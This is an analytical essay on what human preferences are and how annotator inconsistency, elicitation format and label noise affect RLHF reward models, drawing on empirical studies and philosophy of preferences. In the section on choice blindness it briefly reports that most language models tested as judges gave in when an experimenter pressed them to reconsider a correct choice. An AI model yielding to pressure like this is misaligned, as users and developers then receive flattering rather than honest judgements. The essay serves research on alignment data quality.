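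But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one answer better. An appendix reports a much higher rate of 54.9% in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That rate stays between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts have to be. Closer prompts should make real inconsistency easier to separate from reasonable differences, so the rate may mostly reflect how much people's scores vary in general.

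The researchers then kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, the same answer and the same model, and sorted them by hand:

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artefact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral and political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
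| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 44 pairs, 57% were non-attitudes and 32% were constructed preferences. The researchers had already selected these pairs for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common either category is among annotators' judgements in general.

The researchers sorted the ratings largely by whether they could imagine someone having a preference about the content. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because no plausible preference would produce such scores. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because someone could see the answer as balanced or as evasive.

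Ghafouri and colleagues used content as one criterion for assigning their categories, yet they take the close match between content and category as support for their scheme. The scores hardly distinguish the two main groups, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. All 44 pairs also fail the test of consistency over time, although failing it was supposed to be a sign of non-attitudes.

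Another possible explanation for the greeting's scores is that the annotator thought it was fine each time but was unsure what score a fine greeting deserves. It could get 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because there is nothing to praise. She might still choose it over a rude reply every time. Her score would then be arbitrary, like the prices people gave in the anchoring experiments, but her ranking would not be.

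### The same request in other words

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), American annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. They judged users' requests rather than chatbots' answers, so their ratings are only a rough guide to the judgements that reward models usually learn from.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose seven pairs of similar prompts. Annotators' ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But in four of the pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful, which they count as consistent in their appendix.

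The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that both prompts asked for the same thing. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases overall, but the pairs varied a lot:

| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
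| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The average scores for the two prompts also differed by 15 points, so the wording tended to push annotators in the same direction. However, one version mentions ignoring alarms, and only one researcher judged whether the prompts were equivalent. For the app prompts, the averages barely differed, so the individual differences must have mostly cancelled out.

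No one in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so it is hard to know how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording and how much from people giving a slightly different score each time they use a 100-point scale.

### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the average variance of random sets of her ratings. They treat a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. Suppose an annotator rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. If random sets of five of her ratings have an average variance of 1,000, her ratio is 0.8.

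Five prompts about privacy may range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator will give them different ratings, while someone who rates every privacy prompt 60 will look perfectly consistent.

Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators above it did. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift that filtering causes, but removing one of two equal groups moves the overall average by only about half the difference between them.

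To measure the effect on majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the judgement on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that PluriHarms contains 150 prompts. If the simulation used all of them, keeping only the more consistent half changed 11.3% of judgements. Only adding the changes from both halves gives a figure close to 18.6%.

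Even 11.3% would matter to a developer, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. If the consistent annotators are simply stricter, filtering changes whose preferences count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

One objection they consider is that a richer statistical model might account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator her own error rate. They reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, and that errors which lean towards leniency don't average out. They accept that if someone picks an answer in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they worry that the same model would treat a non-attitude, or a response to surface wording, in the same way.

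Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and content. This is only a partial answer, since someone can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. In PRISM, one annotator gave 91 and then 50 to an answer that just repeated the prompt, which the researchers themselves attribute to confusion or inattention.

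### Choices that someone secretly swapped

In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and often explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with 50 annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the next page labelled the rejected answer as the one the annotator had selected and asked why it was better. In 182 of 200 cases (91%), the annotator's explanation didn't mention a swap.

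That doesn't mean she had forgotten her choice. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which answer each explanation was about:

| Explanation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the answer she had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

When people didn't object to the swap but gave specific reasons, those reasons fitted their original choice 62% of the time. Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

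Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was unstable. An employer might forget which of two applicants she ranked first and defend the wrong one, but still pick her original choice after rereading both applications. Testing stability would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work. Wu cites earlier research in which people's later choices and voting intentions moved towards the positions they had mistakenly defended. If annotators did the same, the swap would have changed a preference rather than revealed that none existed.

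The 91% figure is also not an error rate for training data, because an annotation platform normally records a choice before anyone can swap it. It is more worrying that Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, about the rate expected if a typical pair of responses divided people 67 to 33. But this rate measures disagreement between people, each of whom might be quite sure of their own choice.

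Replacing annotators with language models creates a different problem. Nine of the fifteen models that Wu tested almost always corrected an experimenter who calmly misreported their choice. But when the experimenter reported their choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, most models usually gave in.

### Reversing the labels

Wu then asked how many wrong labels it would take to spoil a reward model. The experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs, and reversed a random share of its "chosen" and "rejected" labels. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, the share of test pairs on which it agreed with the original labels fell as follows:

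| Labels reversed | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved it for this model, and reversing about 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion parameters.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random labelling errors shrink the gap between a reward model's scores long before they change its ranking. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, which gives A a lead of 1.1. If the experimenter reverses 20% of the labels at random, the share for A becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, and A's lead falls to 0.62. A still comes first, and in theory stays ahead until half the labels are wrong.

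Non-random errors can do more harm than random ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This matters because annotators' judgements are probably least reliable when the answers are close.

Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of answers. This was almost inevitable, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only those scores would still think the answers were improving.

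Wu describes the reversed labels as "corrupted", which treats the original choices as the standard. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people choose when they see two answers side by side, because a model that learns from reversed labels will get some of those choices wrong. But the experiment can't show that the original labels captured a preference people already had before they were asked. If a developer had changed some of the labels by collecting ratings instead of comparisons, neither set would be a corrupted version of the other.

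### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants watched pairs of short clips in which a vehicle drove around a grid, and said which path they preferred. They had all learned beforehand that the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

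An algorithm that learns from such answers must rely on an assumption about what people base them on. People might judge by the points earned in the clip, which the researchers call partial return, or by how far the driving falls short of the best possible, which the researchers call regret. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and picks up a coin, for −2 points, while another makes three moves towards its destination, for −3. The first has the higher partial return, but it ends up six moves further from the destination, so it has the greater regret.

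When the researchers displayed either quantity next to the clips, people's answers moved towards the corresponding rule. Teaching people to use a rule also moved their answers towards it, at least in the same game, with ten people in each group. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to answer that way. In a version of the game with random events, a question written to favour a third rule moved answers towards regret instead.

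Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their procedures change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible here, since everyone had learned the same scoring. It means people can give different answers under different procedures even when their values are fixed and known. The researchers could also check the results by seeing how well a vehicle drove after learning from the answers. Most of the changes in procedure helped, although training people to use partial return made the results worse in the original game.

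Annotators who judge chatbot answers haven't learned a scoring system, and nobody can check their judgements by watching a vehicle reach its destination. If a developer trained annotators to look for thoroughness, a reward model might predict their choices better. But we couldn't tell from the better predictions whether the training had helped them express how much they already cared about thoroughness or had made them care more.

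### Ratings, comparisons and averages

Comparing answers may produce more agreement than rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings both ways and, on almost every criterion, agreed with one another more when comparing. But this doesn't make comparison the better guide to what people want. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, found that comparisons can exaggerate unimportant differences in tone or style. If the same is true of people, they may agree more because seeing two options together draws everyone's attention to the same small difference.

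Average preferences can also be much steadier than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of chatbot answers containing adverts and repeatedly split the data into random halves. Preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't.

Two groups of annotators could agree on average even if no annotator had a settled preference. Suppose each of 1,000 annotators has a 60% chance of picking answer A whenever she sees it next to B. If we split them into two groups of 500, the share picking A in each group will usually be within about four points of 60%, although any one person might change her answer tomorrow. A reward model then has a stable target as long as the procedure stays the same. But both groups answered the same question, so we can't tell from their agreement how much the wording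 or format affected their choices.

### Where judgements look settled

Judgements look most settled when one answer is plainly better or a request is plainly harmless. Almost everyone gave similar ratings to the two questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, offer some indirect support. They had three people estimate how many out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, then compared the estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. (These were guesses about other people's preferences, and nobody repeated them later.)

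Slight preferences between two acceptable answers and ratings of borderline requests look less settled. Exact scores are even less settled, since an annotator can be sure that a greeting is fine without knowing whether it deserves 50 or 100.

The dense piano plan and the encouraging answer are both acceptable, so an annotator's preference between them may well be one of the less settled kind. A developer could check by having the annotator repeat both the comparison and the ratings a few days later. The annotator might again prefer the dense plan side by side but rate the encouraging answer higher on its own. Her judgements would then be stable under each procedure, and repeating them again would not show which judgement the reward model should match.

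## Preferences as dispositions, and which conditions of choice count

If an annotator would prefer the dense piano plan (A) whenever she saw it beside the encouraging answer (B), that is true of her before she has seen either, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has causal properties that would produce that response in the right circumstances. If preferences are dispositions to choose or judge, a person can have one that she has never expressed or thought about, and a reward model can get it wrong.

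### Dispositions behind choices

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues that economists already use the word "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another given certain beliefs. In his example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so a preference can't just be a pattern of choices.

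One can know that a vase is fragile without knowing what happens inside it when it breaks. Similarly, different mechanisms can underlie the same preference. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers it to him, his stomach turns. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and eventually he refuses out of habit. Guala thinks Tony has the same preference on all three occasions.

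The experiments on constructed preferences suggest that people often work out an answer on the spot, but working it out may be the mechanism behind a disposition. If an annotator would work out the same answer whenever someone asked her, she had the preference beforehand in the same sense that the vase was fragile.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, thinks of human preferences as mental rankings that take into account everything the person considers relevant to a choice. He doesn't require the rankings to be well informed, carefully considered or stable. He points out that we can't infer whether a person prefers bran flakes or toast with marmalade from the fact that they have never chosen between them. If we predict that they would choose the toast, we attribute to them a present disposition to choose it if they believed they had the choice.

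A disposition to choose need not amount to an ordering. Guala describes someone comparing three cars:

- Comfort: X is best, then Y, then Z.
- Speed: Z is best, then X, then Y.
- Price: Y is best, then Z, then X.

If she always picks the car that beats the other on most counts, she will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. These choices are settled before anyone shows her two cars, so a proxy can mispredict them, and any proxy that gives each car a single score must mispredict at least one of them. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons fits them best by scoring the cars equally, so it gives even odds on choices she would make the same way every time. Three annotators whose individual rankings are consistent can produce the same cycle by majority vote, as Guala shows with a hiring committee.

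### When the question creates the disposition

Someone who would choose A over B when asked may not already prefer A, because asking her could create the preference. Philosophers who study dispositions raise a standard objection of this kind to defining a disposition by what would happen if it were tested. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagines a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire isn't live beforehand.

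A question can work like Martin's device. Suppose an annotator has never cared whether a practice plan includes sight-reading. A developer asks her to choose between a plan with sight-reading and one without. The contrast makes her start to care, so she picks the plan with sight-reading. It was true all along that she would pick this plan if asked, but she didn't prefer it until the question made her care.

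David Lewis proposed a repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, to have a disposition, a thing must already have some property that would last long enough to help cause the response. If the annotator already wanted learners to be able to play unfamiliar pieces, and this wish explains her answer, then she preferred the plan with sight-reading before anyone asked. She did not already prefer it if she formed the wish only because she was asked.

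A disposition can determine choices a person has never faced and still be open to change. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, gives the example of Eve, who gets a utility of 100 from hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 from a Beyoncé song. Because she always picks the option with the highest expected utility, these utilities determine her choices even from menus nobody has offered her. For instance, she would take a 75% chance of Aerosmith and a 25% chance of Beyoncé (worth 95) over the reverse (worth 85). But if she had spent time with Beyoncé fans, the 80 might have been higher, and she would have chosen differently from many menus.

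Eliciting a preference could draw a response from an existing disposition or change the disposition. Suppose a person gives more weight to money when she prices bets than when she chooses between them. If she weighs money as she did before the next time she chooses, she probably has one lasting disposition that responds differently to the two formats. If pricing leaves her caring more about money in later choices, it has changed the disposition. The anchoring experiments look more like a change, since students' first answers influenced their later ones.

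### Two frames out of three

A disposition may also give different results in different frames without changing. Imagine that a developer shows an annotator A and B together and asks her about them in three ways, on different days. Asked which answer is better, she picks A. Asked which she would keep, she picks A again. But asked which she would delete, she deletes A and leaves B. (People do sometimes reverse their preferences between accepting and rejecting, according to a review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.)

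A majority vote can't settle the matter, because the count depends on how one divides up the frames. If the developer also asked which answer she would save, A might win three times out of four. If the developer then asked which she would discard and which she would remove, the count might be tied at three each.

There are at least three ways to describe her. She may have a preference for A that something interfered with when the developer asked what to delete. Perhaps she is used to clicking on the answer she likes, and clicked on A without noticing the word "delete". Philosophers compare this to a fragile glass in protective packing, which wouldn't break if someone dropped it but is still fragile.

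Alternatively, she may weakly prefer A and favour it two times out of three on average, however the developer asks. Such a person would have a 44% chance of favouring A in exactly two of three questions (3 × (2/3)² × (1/3)), so her answers wouldn't be surprising.

Or her preference may depend on the frame but be stable, so that she would give the same three answers next week. A's detailed advice stands out when she looks for something to keep, and its length stands out when she looks for something to delete.

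Repeating the questions would help to tell these explanations apart. If she answered each one five times and never changed an answer, a weak preference would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that pattern only about once in 14,000 attempts. The developer would have to make sure that she wasn't just remembering her earlier answers. To test for interference, the developer could add a message saying "You are about to delete the dense plan" and see whether she changes her mind.

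Suppose the developer collects plenty of judgements, but all in one frame. What the reward model misses depends on which description is true:

| Description | Trained on what she would keep | Trained on what she would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for A, with interference | Ranks A first and misses nothing | Ranks B first and misses her preference, despite fitting her answers |
| Weak preference for A | Puts A ahead by ln 2, or about 0.7, and misses nothing | The same |
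| Preference that depends on the frame | Ranks A first and conflicts with what she would delete | Ranks B first and conflicts with what she would keep |

How we can describe the case depends partly on what we mean by a preference. Hausman holds that everything that influences a choice, other than beliefs and constraints, does so through the person's preferences. On his view, if the word "delete" changes her choice without misleading her or limiting what she can do, it must have changed her preference. *A New Definition of and Role for Preferences in Positive Economics* (2017) instead treats a preference as only one influence on behaviour, so people can choose against their preferences, for example out of duty or commitment. This leaves more room to say that the word interfered with her choice without changing her preference, but a researcher then needs some way to identify her preference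 when her choices don't follow it.

In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke suggests that when economists say someone likes x at least as much as y, they mean that in some circumstance she would choose x when y was also available. If different frames count as different circumstances, the annotator likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, so she is indifferent. That seems wrong for someone who gives a firm answer every time. Clarke does exclude circumstances in which her ordinary preferences would differ from her actual ones, but to apply that exclusion we would need to know whether the word "delete" changes her preference, which is what we are trying to find out.

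Another way to remove the conflict is to describe the options more finely. Hausman mentions a person who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. Her preferences are consistent because bread with butter available is a different option from bread without it. One could say that "A when asked what to keep" and "A when asked what to delete" are also different options. But unlike the butter, which changes the breakfast, the question doesn't change the advice the learner receives. If every difference in wording creates a new option, no pattern of choices could be inconsistent.

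A preference can depend on a frame and still be a disposition. Guala makes this point about Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A developer could give a reward model the frame as an extra input, and it might then predict all three of the annotator's answers. But the developer would still have to choose which frame to input when using the model to train a chatbot.

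### Full information and reflection

We call a coat blue because of how it looks in daylight, even if it looks black under a street lamp. Similarly, some conditions may be better than others for revealing preferences. Philosophers have mostly proposed conditions in which the person is well informed and has thought things through.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. A person's wish for a career in law fails this test if it would disappear once she had a vivid idea of the working day.

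In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed and rational version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear fluids, and Railton takes this as the guide to what is good for him. Railton asks what the informed person would want for his uninformed self, not for himself. Otherwise, a piano lesson could count as no good for a beginner, because his informed self would already know what it teaches.

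In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Lewis says that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict may desire a drug without valuing it. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

These are theories of what is good for someone, or of value in general, so they aren't meant to describe what people prefer. But one could use them to choose an elicitation procedure. An annotator's judgement would then count for more if she knew how learners had done with each plan and had imagined what it would be like to follow it.

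David Sobel doubts that anyone could meet such conditions. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argues that to compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what living each one is like. Someone who has spent years in a city can't then find out what it is like never to have left her village. If she samples the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, so her verdict might depend on the order. She could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel sees no reason to trust her judgement after such a shock.

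Connie Rosati raises another objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person makes of a fact depends on her character, and she might need a very different character to take in so much information. It is then unclear why this changed person's wishes should have any authority over the original person.

The problem of order arises even when no one has to imagine other lives. Suppose an annotator learns that people who follow the dense plan improve faster, and later that half of them give up within a month. She might accept the dropout rate as a drawback of a serious method. Had she heard about the dropouts first, she might have dismissed the faster progress as true only of those who stayed. In the experiments on query theory, people similarly set different prices for an object depending on whether they first considered reasons for or against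 owning it. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from six for three facts to more than three million for ten.

Someone who favours full information can reply that the objection applies only to pairs of answers on which the annotator's verdict depends on the order in which she hears the facts. If she would prefer A whatever the order, the objection doesn't affect that preference.

### One answer or two

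The choice of conditions is a practical problem for developers, because an annotator usually compares two answers, while a user usually sees only one. Psychologists call these joint and separate evaluation. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that people's preferences can reverse between the two even when the response format stays the same.

In one of his experiments, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer who would use a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs but had an average of 4.9. In another, 202 students priced two CD players, one with less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other with room for more discs (20 against 5). Some students saw both options and others saw only one, but they all said how much they would pay:

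| Option | Average price, seen together | Average price, seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with more experience | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with better grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with less distortion | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with room for more discs | $204 | $256 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot, so they went by the grades when they saw only one candidate. Seeing both candidates let them tell that one had far more experience.

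He tested this by telling another group of students that distortion in CD players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal disappeared. Students who saw both players together would pay $222 for the one with less distortion and $186 for the one that held more discs, while students who saw only one would pay $222 for the first or $177 for the second. This is good evidence that information matters, because adding a single fact brought separate evaluation into line with joint evaluation.

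But such information may be given in several ways that are all true and have different effects. Hsee and colleagues point out that test scores of 610 and 590 will seem further apart to someone who hears that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who hears that they run from 400 to 800. Both ranges could be accurate if one covers most candidates and the other covers all of them. The students also can't learn from the range of distortion whether they would hear any difference between the two CD players at home.

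In some cases joint evaluation is clearly better. Hsee (1998) showed students one or both of two dinnerware sets. The smaller had 24 intact pieces, and the larger had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Students who saw only one set would pay more if it was the smaller one, but those who saw both would pay more for the larger. Anyone who bought the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more than the smaller set contained, so the case for joint evaluation here doesn't rest only on the students' choices.

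Other reversals offer no such reason. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw the options together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated each option separately, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone who considers the $600 offer alone already knows what both people will get. She lacks only the alternative, and telling her about it turns the task into a joint evaluation. Her resentment at getting less than her neighbour might distract her from her real interests, or it might reflect something she cares about but overlooks when she compares the options.

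Legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable. The same question arises with gambles. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear*, people who evaluated gambles separately preferred those with more variable payoffs, whether they were choosing or setting prices.

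Hsee's explanation fits the two piano answers quite well. A beginner can easily tell whether an answer is encouraging, but can't tell that it leaves out half of what a teacher would cover unless she sees a fuller one. Side-by-side comparison would therefore favour the dense plan, while separate ratings would favour the encouraging answer. To test this, the developer could tell people who rate a single answer how many topics such answers usually cover. If the dense plan then gets higher ratings, the encouraging answer was probably ahead because people didn't know what was missing. If the encouraging answer stays ahead, people may find the dense plan off-putting, and a learner who sees it alone might too.

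### Choosing the conditions

To say that one set of conditions reveals what the annotator really prefers, the developer needs a standard for judging conditions. The developer can't get this standard from the annotator's choices, because they favour A under some conditions and B under others. If the developer doesn't privilege any conditions, a reward model will conflict with some of the annotator's judgements whichever option it ranks first, and neither conflict is worse than the other.

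One option is to ask the annotator which method she trusts more. After seeing that she favours A in comparisons and B in separate ratings, she might say that she trusts the comparison more because it made her notice what B left out. Railton and Lewis both rely on higher-order wants of this kind. Her answer could depend on how the developer asks, as with Steiner's meta-preferences, so it isn't an independent standard. Still, it may be more stable than her original preference. If she endorsed the comparison however the developer phrased the question, the developer would have a reason to use it that she accepts.

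Another reply is that the standard depends on what the reward model is for, just as we judge paint in daylight for a garden fence and by lamplight for a theatre set. If the purpose is to predict how users will react to an answer, separate evaluation is the natural choice. If the purpose is to help them learn the piano, a comparison by someone who knows how learners got on may be a better guide, because what matters is which answer works. The facts about use don't determine which purpose to choose, and the developer and the learners may want different things. But they can discuss what to build without first discovering the annotator's one true preference.

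One can also rule out bad conditions without finding the best one. If an annotator clicks the wrong button, or wrongly believes that an answer ends halfway through, the resulting judgement is mistaken by the annotator's own standards. Economists have developed related methods for setting aside choices that people make in error. Calling a judgement mistaken does presuppose a standard, but a much weaker one than full information, and people who disagree about whether joint or separate evaluation is better can both accept it.

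Several acceptable conditions will probably remain, and the annotator may choose A under some and B under others. But if she would rank a curt, vague answer last under all of them, a reward model that ranks it first is wrong about her preferences, even if nobody can say whether she prefers A or B.

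## Preferences as the best interpretation of behaviour

People usually work out what a friend wants by finding the account that makes most sense of what she says, does and complains about, rather than by identifying the ideal conditions for asking her. Interpretationists think there is nothing more to preferring A to B than being assigned that preference by the best overall interpretation of one's behaviour. How a person would choose under various conditions is still evidence, but no single set of conditions has to be the right one.

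### Beliefs and desires together

A woman who takes an umbrella to work may want to stay dry and expect rain, or she may want to return it to a colleague and expect sunshine. We can't tell what she wants without knowing something about her beliefs. Donald Davidson makes a similar point about speech in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). An interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker's language can't start from detailed knowledge of her beliefs, so he has to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time. Davidson takes decision theory as a guide to how the interpreter could do this.

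Ramsey had found a way to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose a woman prefers £10 to nothing. We let her choose between a bet that pays £10 if the next card is red and one that pays £10 if it is black. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think the two colours equally likely. We now know one of her beliefs, and can use bets on the card to measure how much she wants other things. But this works only if she chooses sensibly, given her beliefs and desires. If she wasn't paying attention, we can't infer from her indifference that she thinks the colours equally likely.

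Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles that an interpretation should satisfy, most of them about language. Two bear directly on preferences:

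- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions has the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- Charity: Karl should desire what we desire, or what we would have desired in his place. This allows for differences in upbringing, such as having learned to like raw eel.

Lewis takes these principles from common sense and thinks they define what beliefs and desires are. If a set of beliefs and desires conforms to the principles well enough, that makes it Karl's.

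*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that, on one way of applying the two principles, any behaviour would confirm them. If Karl walks into a glass door, we can always say he wanted to walk into glass doors. But that desire also has to fit the rest of what he does. If he walks round every other glass door and swears when he hits this one, "he didn't see it" is a better interpretation.

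### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a test from information theory. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that form five bars, with some dots the wrong colour. One can describe the grid by specifying the bars and listing the exceptions.

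The same test applies to choices. Suppose an annotator has judged 900 pairs of answers. Recording each choice separately takes 900 bits. If she picked the more thorough answer in all but 40 pairs, we can instead record the rule "she picks the more thorough answer" and list the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 400 bits, which leaves about 500 for stating the rule. If she had picked at random, there would be about 450 exceptions, and the list would take about 4,500 bits. A preference for thoroughness is a real pattern in the first case but not in the second.

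Dennett's test uses two criteria for a good interpretation, how well it fits the behaviour and how simple it is. Davidson and Lewis add a third, which is how rational, or at least how recognizably human, it makes the person out to be. These criteria can conflict, because an interpreter can always improve the fit by adding another odd wish, but doing so makes the description longer and the person seem less recognizably human.

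### Two scores for the same comparisons

A reward model interprets a small sample of someone's behaviour. Suppose a learner uses a chatbot that sometimes shows her two practice plans and asks which she prefers. She picks the medium plan over the short one 75% of the time, the long plan over the medium one 75% of the time, and the long plan over the short one 90% of the time. One score function gives a plan 0.55 points for each exercise, and another gives it 1.1 points for each compliment:

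| Answer | Exercises | Compliments | Exercise score | Compliment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Medium plan | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Long plan | 6 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Drill sheet | 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pep talk | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |

She has compared only the first three, and both functions fit those comparisons perfectly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first function implies that she would pick the drill sheet over the pep talk 90% of the time, and the second implies that she would pick the pep talk 90% of the time.

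We can use her other behaviour to choose between these interpretations. Say she has saved both the drill sheet and the pep talk, and opens the drill sheet on nine of the next ten days. She also tells a friend that she liked the long plan because it gave her plenty to practise. Wanting exercises explains all of this. If she wanted compliments, we would need separate explanations for why she keeps opening a page without any and why she misled her friend. The first interpretation is better, so a reward model that learned the compliment score is wrong about what she wants.

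Now suppose the developer does show her the drill sheet and the pep talk together, and she picks the pep talk 90% of the time. The compliment score fits every comparison and makes no same-procedure miss. But she still goes back to the drill sheet, and minutes after choosing a pep talk she often complains that it gave her nothing to do. The best interpretation may be that she wants exercises but praise sways her on a first reading. If so, the reward model has missed her preference even though it predicts all her answers.

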